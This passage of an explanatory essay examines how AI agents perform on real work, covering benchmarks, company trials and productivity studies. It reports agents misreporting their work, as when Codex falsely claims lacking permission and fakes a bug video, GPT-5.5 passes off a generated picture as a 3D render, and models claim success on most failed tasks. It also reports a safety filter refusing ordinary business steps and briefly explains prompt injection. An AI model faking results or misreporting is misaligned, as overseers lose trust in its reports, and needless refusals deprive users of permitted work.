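*Lost context* means that the agent once had the information it needed but no longer does. Binksmith mentions an agent that stopped writing in its notes that it had a Twitter account and never posted again. Notes can also change when an agent shortens them. Tekofsky describes how Gemini 3.1 made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents there were only talking to themselves. After it compressed its notes, the reason had become a danger of "context collapse within the simulation".

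The remaining failures come from *poor judgement*, where the agent has the access, software and information it needs but acts badly. At Christmas 2025, the Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the agents decided to send thank-you emails. One arrived as intended in the inbox of the programmer Rob Pike, who had not asked for it, and Simon Willison traced it back to the project. In AutomationBench, too, agents often gave up after a first search found nothing, or stopped after processing part of a list.

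An agent's explanation of why it failed is unreliable. Luu describes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* how he asked Codex for a video that showed a bug in the real program. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission and offered a video from a test environment instead. The video was convincing, but Codex had built the environment to fake the bug. Anyone who believed the reply would have blamed missing access. Agents can also be honestly mistaken. The Village agents long believed that they lacked permission to publish websites through GitHub, although any of them could have switched the feature on.

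Luna's first dismissal of an employee shows how the sorting works. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

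Luna's delay was at least partly due to the policy dropping out of its context, and one line in the instructions it loads every day might have prevented this. Missing access doesn't explain the delay. Luna couldn't end the employment itself, because Andon Labs is the legal employer, but it could have made its recommendation at any time. The interface also worked, since Luna found the policy once it searched.

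But Luna knew about the lateness, and a manager who keeps issuing warnings might be expected to check the rules, so failing to search for them was poor judgement. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. We can't tell from the incident how much each cause contributed, because the company reminded Luna of the policy and questioned the employee's future in the same message. To separate the causes, the company would have had to supply the policy alone and wait to see what Luna did.

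### Why organisations withhold access

Developers can reverse a change to code, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as a wrong email that a client has already read. Suppose an agent saves $5 of staff time with each email, and a seriously wrong email costs $5,000. The agent is worth using only if fewer than one email in 1,000 is seriously wrong. Anthropic kept Claudius away from payment forms even in the second round, so that a person would check every purchase.

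An agent with a mailbox also reads whatever strangers send it. The harness puts the text of an email or web page into the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there to make it leak a file or send money. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It is hard to prevent because agents must sometimes obey text they find. In the Meridian task, for example, the agent should follow rules in an email, and an attacker's email could look much the same. Shepard and Salimans noticed the resemblance, so their requests tell the agent to consult the policy. In a real company, somebody has to tell the agent which documents have authority. Claudius's customers succeeded through persuasion alone, without hidden instructions.

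It may also be unclear who answers for what an agent does. Claudius offered an employee a job at an illegal wage, without the authority to do so. If the employee had taken the offer seriously, Anthropic would have had to sort it out. Andon Labs avoids this problem by employing Luna's staff itself, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The AI Village restricted its agents after they misused their freedom. The organisers must now approve any message an agent wants to send to a stranger, and do so only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith says the agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it.

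Restrictions also block some useful work. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter refused steps in so many ordinary business tasks that an older model, Opus 5, had to help with about 40% of the tasks.

Companies therefore face a circular problem, because they won't give an agent access until they trust it, and they can't trust it without a record of how it behaves with access. The record also has to be long. In the email example, the company needs to know that fewer than one email in 1,000 is seriously wrong. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3,000 emails in a row without a serious mistake, because an agent that makes a serious mistake in one email in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of getting through that many without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A new model may behave differently, so the company would have to start the count again with each release.

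The agent's own reports can't replace this record, so somebody has to inspect the results. Shepard and Salimans found that GPT-5.4 reported success in 84% of the tasks it failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91% and Opus 4.7 in 72%.

A simulation can provide the first part of the record without any risk. Zapier originally built AutomationBench to decide which models it should deploy. The results so far are a reason for caution. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 0.55 rule violations per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5. A simulation also leaves out people like the Wall Street Journal's reporters, who keep looking for new ways to fool an agent.

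The other way for an agent to build a track record is to prepare actions that a person must approve. Each proposal shows what the agent would have done by itself. Luu has built a system in which agents turn customer complaints into proposed code fixes. A colleague reviews every fix, and so far the team knows of no false alarms. Such a record is easier to build in programming than in most office work, because a rejected fix does no harm and tests can do part of the checking. This may be one reason coding agents received broad access before agents that handle email or money.

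## How often do well-equipped agents finish a whole piece of work?

The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how often agents produce work that a paying client would accept. A program can grade most tasks in a simulated workplace, because a customer record is either right or wrong, but a client judges an animation or a floor plan as a whole. When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the test's projects. By July 2026 the best result was about 16%.

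### Jobs that freelancers had already done

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* by hiring 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and buying samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

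Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's deliverable. The agent gets the brief and the files and works without human help. Three people compare its deliverable with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

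Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with a detailed checklist for each project. They gave this up because a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

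The test leaves out physical work, teamwork, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take months to appear, so it can't show whether an agent would use a mailbox or a project tracker well. But it also removes some common reasons for failure. The professional who did the job supplied the brief and the files, so the agent should have the information it needs, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks are self-contained, even a high score wouldn't mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

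In the first round, Manus, a commercial agent, completed six of the 240 projects, and the other agents completed two to five. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

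Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, particularly when checking requires looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. A better harness might help, and the next round used one.

### From 2.5% to 16%

The new scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table adds two earlier results for comparison and converts the rates into numbers of projects.

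| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 38 |

The organisers gave the three newest models a much better set-up. They started from Claude Code and Codex and added a tool for viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models, GIMP for images, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound. Each agent also had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor (GPU) when the job needed one. It could spend $50 on running the model, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

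A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until this critic was satisfied or the money ran out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the organisers added the critic. They report that it improved the results but don't say by how much.

Fable 5 has two published scores, but the difference is too small to matter. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the original figure of 16.1%, while the Center's page now gives 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would give 14.6%. The newer figure fits 38 successes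 out of 240, so the organisers probably completed the run later and found three more successes.

Chance is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8. The two agents had different results on at most 58 projects, and on that many only if they had no successes in common. Even in that case, if the agents were equally good, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of √58, or about 7.6 projects. Chance could more easily account for the order of the weaker agents. For example, Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects and the older Manus completed six.

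It is harder to say how much of the rise since October 2025 came from better models. The first agents had simpler harnesses and at most $30 per project, according to the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The organisers then changed the harness, the budget and the models together, so they would have to run an older model in the new set-up to separate the effects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare, because both worked in Claude Code with the same desktop and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, mainly to offset its higher price, so the better model probably accounts for most of the 18 extra projects.

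In the July results, an agent with professional software, a GPU, a day of working time and a critic still failed on five out of six projects. Missing programs can't explain much of that. A defender of the access argument could reply that the interface was still clumsy. An agent that works from screenshots sees an animation as a series of still pictures, which makes jerky movement hard to notice.

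Fable 5 still topped the leaderboard in late July. Stronger models have come out since, so today's best agents would probably complete more than 16% of the projects.

### An automated judge and a faked picture

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the organisers tried to replace them with an agent. This judging agent opened both deliverables in the appropriate programs, inspected them as a client would and decided whether to accept the work of the agent being tested. The organisers adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human judges had. They then used it to judge the work of two newer models.

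| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted GPT-5.5's deliverables on 43 projects, while people accepted them on 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 (65%) of the 43 that the judge accepted. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help track progress, but its absolute scores make agents look two to three times as successful as they are.

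One project shows how such an error can happen. The client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a cleaned-up plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A professional would build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator and presented it as the render. Someone who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied. A judge had to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to discover the fake. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents are still weak at operating this kind of software.

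The critic in the harness does much the same job as the automated judge and presumably has the same weakness. Its approval can end the revisions, yet people rejected at least 84% of each agent's final deliverables. In some of these cases, the critic may have found the fault but the first agent may have been unable to fix it, or the money may have run out. But if the critic accepts a faked picture, the agent has no reason to go back and build the room.

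So a client still has to check the work. By the earlier formula, an agent saves pT − v hours, where p is its success rate, T is the length of the job, and v is the time spent on briefing and checking. For an 11.5-hour project and a 15.8% success rate, pT is 1.8 hours. The human judges in the first round took an average of 11 minutes per deliverable, although they had a professional's version to compare it with. An agent that usually fails might therefore still save some working time.

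Using the agent might not save money. A 15.8% chance of avoiding a $200 fee is worth about $32, while a run with Fable 5 could cost up to $150. A client would do better to use the agent only for larger jobs or the kinds it does well. At the average fee of $633, the same chance is worth about $100.

### Longer projects were no harder

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks become harder for an AI as they take people longer. But when the organisers grouped the freelance projects by how long the professional had worked on them, the agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The organisers therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon.

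The projects require very different skills. Agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. But they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. So a time horizon of several days in software is weak evidence of how long a job an agent can handle in architecture or animation.

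The evidence that the success rate stays level is still thin. If the 240 projects fell into four equal groups, Fable 5 would have had nine or ten successes in each. Chance alone would often raise or lower such a number by three, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

Length does matter within a narrower set of tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in which an agent operates programs and websites on a computer, such as filing an insurance claim or editing a document. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours. According to the test's developers, whom Clark quotes, performance drops sharply as tasks grow longer. Agents struggled most when they had to track many items, reconcile conflicting information or adapt to changed requirements. These demands become more common in longer tasks of the same kind, whereas a longer freelance job may just involve more drawing.

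### When Epoch tried to automate its own staff

Freelance projects come with a complete brief, but employees have to learn how their organisation likes things done. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own work in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each had one attempt, without human help, at each of 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

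*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. No task scored 100%, the level at which Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

Epoch's staff could have more than 35% of the work left after agents score 65%, because the agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The agents could suggest promising research topics, for example, but had trouble turning a topic into an experiment that someone could run. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the tested models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To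 correct this, someone would have to notice that the finding is false, trace it to the limit, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

Another task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style, and Epoch gave the agent many earlier examples to learn from. Fable 5.1 put so much information into its chart that the point got lost, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In this case, access to the organisation's past work wasn't enough, because the agent also had to infer from it what the designers leave out.

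AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. The researchers had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. The rate at which tasks leave the list would be more informative. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect of AI to grow in this way, as AI becomes good enough at one task after another for people to stop doing them.

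No further task has clearly passed it yet. In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

Agents in investment banking also produced work that was only partly right, even with good files and data. Missing accounts are less likely to explain the remaining failures, since Epoch's agents had a workspace and a Google account. Missing context could still be a cause, because a new employee with the same documents could also ask colleagues questions, while the agents had no help.

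### Programming and research

Agents do best at programming, but even there, code that passes its tests isn't always finished. In the comparison of harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the two stronger models solved about 96% or more of the tasks, which means their code passed the tests. In the refund example, a change that used the wrong time zone also passed its tests. Code that passes can also duplicate something the project already has, or be so hard to read that nobody wants to maintain it.

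Agents finish research tasks less often. Without human help, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of those lasting two to four hours, according to the November figures mentioned earlier. For a three-hour task, pT is about 83 minutes, so the agent saves time if a researcher can brief it and check its work in less time. This is realistic for many tasks, which helps explain why researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail about half the time.

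Complete research projects are much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new method for training models. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper that the agents' models had never seen. The best agents achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

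This comparison is demanding because many research ideas come to nothing, and Epoch compared the agents with one that had worked well enough to publish. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not have reached 100% either. Still, the agents had a clear goal and the means to run experiments, so a lack of access didn't cause their shortfall.

### Twenty steps at 95%

The same agents can meet 65% of Epoch's requirements and complete none of the tasks because a whole piece of work usually has many parts, and one serious mistake can spoil it. Suppose a project has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability r, and every step must be right. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely, the chance of finishing the project is

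P = rⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes a 20-step project 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. This four-point improvement might look minor on a benchmark of single steps, but it more than doubles the number of finished projects. An agent can therefore seem excellent in short demonstrations and still fail at most long jobs.

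Checking changes this calculation, because a mistake that the agent catches and corrects doesn't spoil the project. Suppose the agent checks each step, the check never rejects correct work but catches 90% of mistakes, and the agent redoes a step until it passes. By the formula given earlier for automated tests, the share of accepted steps that are right rises from 95% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 99.5%

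The chance of finishing 20 steps then rises from 36% to 90%. Much of the benefit of a good harness probably comes from catching mistakes in this way. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the chance is about 60%, and if it catches none, as when the automated judge accepts a faked picture, it stays at 36%. A critic that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may well misread the same pictures, and so miss the mistakes that clients notice first.

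The assumption of independence is often wrong. An agent that misunderstands the brief will get many steps wrong for the same reason, and an agent that suits a job well may get all of them right. When successes and failures cluster like this, agents finish more projects than the formula predicts from their average success per step. At the extreme, an agent could do every step right in 95% of projects and every step wrong in the other 5%. It would then succeed at 95% of steps and also finish 95% of projects.

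Results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that mistakes do cluster. In mid-2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit and got 20.6% of the tasks completely right. If a typical task had ten equal parts and the agent had an independent 54.8% chance at each, it would complete only about 0.2% of the tasks (0.548¹⁰). It completed far more than that, so it must have done some tasks well throughout and others badly.

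Clustering can also explain why success on the freelance projects didn't fall with length. Suppose an agent can do everything required by 16% of the projects, but each of the others includes at least one thing it can't do, such as judging whether a 3D model looks right. It would complete 16% of the projects whether they took two hours or 50. Doing each step more reliably wouldn't help it much with the rest, because it would first have to learn the missing skill.

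Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took almost twice as long per task. These scores should be compared with the earlier 54.8% if they include partial credit, or with the earlier 20.6% if they count only fully correct tasks, in which case progress has been much greater.

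## Why do large gains on single tasks become small gains in output?

Developers who use AI agents write far more code than before, but they release only a little more software. The best evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. The tests described so far mostly measured what agents deliver alone. On GitHub, people choose the tasks, correct the agent and decide what to publish, so the data show how much agents add to the whole production process.

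A developer writes lines of code in files and saves a set of related changes as a *commit*. The developer then opens a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review one or more commits and merge them into the project. The project's developers may later publish a *release*, a numbered version for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. A *synchronous agent*, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An *asynchronous agent*, such as the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, works alone and then submits a pull request.

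### How the GitHub study worked

Nobody assigned these tools at random, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would mislead. Demirer and colleagues used a *matched event study* instead:

1. They found the week in which each developer started using a tool, from Microsoft's records or from traces that the tool leaves in public code.
2. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active, and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. People often try a new tool when they are busy, so a match who was idle would have made the tool look too good. Going back a year reduced the risk that the match was secretly using the same kind of tool.
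3. They divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's own average over the 11 weeks before adoption.
4. They subtracted the match's result from the adopter's and averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 8, or 2.0 times the old average, while the matched developer drops from 4 to 3.6, or 0.9 times. The estimated effect is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, a gain of 110%. For asynchronous agents, the researchers counted the work the agent itself signed.

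The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the excitement of a new tool should have worn off. The last column adds the three gains to a starting value of 1.

| | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Combined multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
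| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 |

So a seventeenfold increase in code goes with about 30% more releases. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its code seventeenfold. Agents also tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the top row, but that can't explain why the gain keeps shrinking from commits to releases.

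The release figure is the least certain. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and it varies by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Codex and GitHub's synchronous agent were close to zero.

To check whether their results only reflected busy people adopting new tools, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a program for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits, and Docker may have caused some of it. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% gain from synchronous agents would remain.

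The gain also depends on the model. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off over the summer of 2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. If the rise had come only from developers learning to use the tool, it should have been more gradual.

These percentages overstate the growth in total work because they average over developers rather than commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only about 11%. With synchronous agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits gives an overall rise of about 70%, compared with the average of 109%. Some of the gap between large individual gains and small total gains therefore comes from how the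 gains are averaged rather than from bottlenecks.

### More apps, but no more use

Because a release matters little if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store recovered modestly after years of decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

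Total use of new apps did not increase. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals for Apple, Google and Chrome were flat or falling. The share of new apps on Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have mostly failed to reach users and haven't given people better-matched choices. The second conclusion is less secure. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some users may have found an app that suits them better, even though total use stayed the same.

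The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before. If time and attention are the limit, a better agent wouldn't increase total use, however good its apps were. The data also end in the first half of 2026, which is early, since an app may take years to find users.

The study is also limited because it is observational and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It covers public projects, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies.

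### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Extra code is worth little until someone has reviewed it, combined it with other people's changes and tested the result. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. At each stage, output depends on the work that arrives from the stage before and on the effort that people add. With equal weights, one stage looks like this:

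Y = [0.5·A^(−3) + 0.5·H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI-written work that arrives, H is human effort and Y is output. The exponent is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. For σ = 0.25, the exponent is −3. When σ is close to zero, the scarcer input limits output almost completely.

If A and H are both 1, Y is 1. If the amount of AI work, A, rises to 10 while H stays at 1, A^(−3) drops to 0.001 and the bracket becomes 0.5005. Y is then 1.26, so output rises by 26%.

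| AI work (A) | Output (Y) with human effort at 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.211 |
| 5 | 1.257 |
| 10 | 1.2595 |
| Unlimited | 1.2599 |

Most of the gain in output (Y) comes from the first doubling of A, and raising A beyond 10 adds practically nothing. Output then depends almost entirely on human effort (H). With A at 10, doubling H raises Y from 1.26 to 2.51.

The equal weights are only illustrative. When Demirer and colleagues fitted the formula to the autocomplete results, they got an elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 on work from the previous stage. They used autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines, so any gain at later stages must have come from the gain in lines. Applying the formula five times in a row to the 228% gain in lines gives the predictions in the last column.

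| | Measured gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, the same as autocomplete's actual 228%.

The model fits well, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five measurements and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the model highly stylised. The conclusion is also sensitive to the elasticity, σ. With equal weights and unlimited AI work, output rises by at most 26% if σ is 0.25, but doubles if σ is 0.5 and reaches eight times its original level if σ is 0.75.

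The formula also keeps human effort at each stage fixed, but developers who no longer have to type code can spend that time reviewing it. If writing code took half of their day, human effort on everything else could double, and output in the example would reach 2.51 rather than 1.26. Kwa considers the case where the other work is a strict bottleneck on Anthropic's output of code. If that work previously took half of people's time, no speed-up in coding can more than double their output of code.

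Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, far above that limit. The more plausible explanations are that agents also sped up the other work, or that people now merge more lines for the same amount of useful change. The rise could also mean that coding took seven eighths of the staff's time before, but that seems unlikely.

The GitHub results suggest that agents help with more than writing code. If synchronous agents had helped only with that, the fitted formula would predict 32% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured gains were 109% and 20%. Asynchronous agents increased pull requests more than commits because they create pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between gains in code and gains in releases to narrow as agents take over later stages.

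### Do tasks really get faster?

More commits don't necessarily mean faster work, since a developer with a new tool may also work more hours. Developers say they are faster, but a randomised trial by METR showed that such impressions can be very wrong. Demirer told MIT Sloan of hearing, for example, that developers can do in minutes what used to take a whole day.

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

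The result applies to the tools of that time and to people who knew their code very well. It doesn't contradict the GitHub study, where the most active developers also gained the least and most agent adopters started later in 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown.

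METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In addition, people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

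Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a third of all tasks and doesn't change the rest. If the tasks would all take equally long without AI, it saves about 17% of the total time. But if developers hold back every task that AI would speed up, the trial will measure no saving. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it estimated, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how large.

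TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the tasks that developers did submit and found some sign of this pattern. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%. These gains are modest compared with stories of days turning into minutes, but the tasks behind such stories may never have entered the trial.

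A real speed-up can be larger than the gain in the value of people's work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have built it without AI because the project hardly needed it.

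Large gains on tasks can also disappear before they reach output without any bottleneck, because people do more of whatever has become easier. Much of that extra work wasn't worth doing before.

The survey probably overstates the gain in value too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could inspect published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

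### Inside companies

Most professional software never appears on public GitHub pages. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills much of that gap with data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which helps companies track their engineers' work. They cover code, calendars and Jira, a program teams use to list their tasks.

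Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton used these differences in timing to compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that hadn't yet. The comparison is fair if both groups would have developed in the same way without the tool.

After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. These gains are much smaller than the GitHub ones, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at each firm, including people who rarely used agents.

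Finished work rose less, if it rose at all. Chen and Stratton counted the jobs that teams closed in Jira, which happens once the code is in use, and the larger projects that they completed. Both counts increased slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The jobs might have become bigger, which would hide a gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each job would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

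They also found no effect on employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but the estimate for engineers alone is too uncertain to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Firms therefore don't seem to have cut staff while keeping output the same, at least not on a large scale.

Surveys of managers cover more industries, but they record what managers believe about their own companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

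Companies didn't have useful agents for much of that three-year period, and an executive may not notice a gain of 1%. The executives who used AI did so for only a short time each week, so they may know little about what it does for an engineer who uses it all day. The executives' answers are good evidence against a large effect across the economy by early 2026, but weak evidence about the effect of well-equipped agents.

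Surveys that ask whether AI met expectations would be even harder to interpret. Suppose AI saves 5% of engineers' time at each of two companies. If one had hoped for 3% and the other for 30%, the first will report success and the second failure. The answers would also be self-reported, and few companies measure such savings carefully enough to know how large they are.

### Why do people still have to review the work?

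Chen and Stratton attribute the lost gains to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the trade press, Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) calls review the next bottleneck, and LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) argues that a developer's main skill is now evaluating code rather than writing it.

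Human review can slow work down for different reasons, which have different implications for the dispute over tooling. The company may lack the infrastructure to check code any other way. It may have the infrastructure but still organise work as it did before agents. Or the agents may make too many mistakes for anyone to skip the review.

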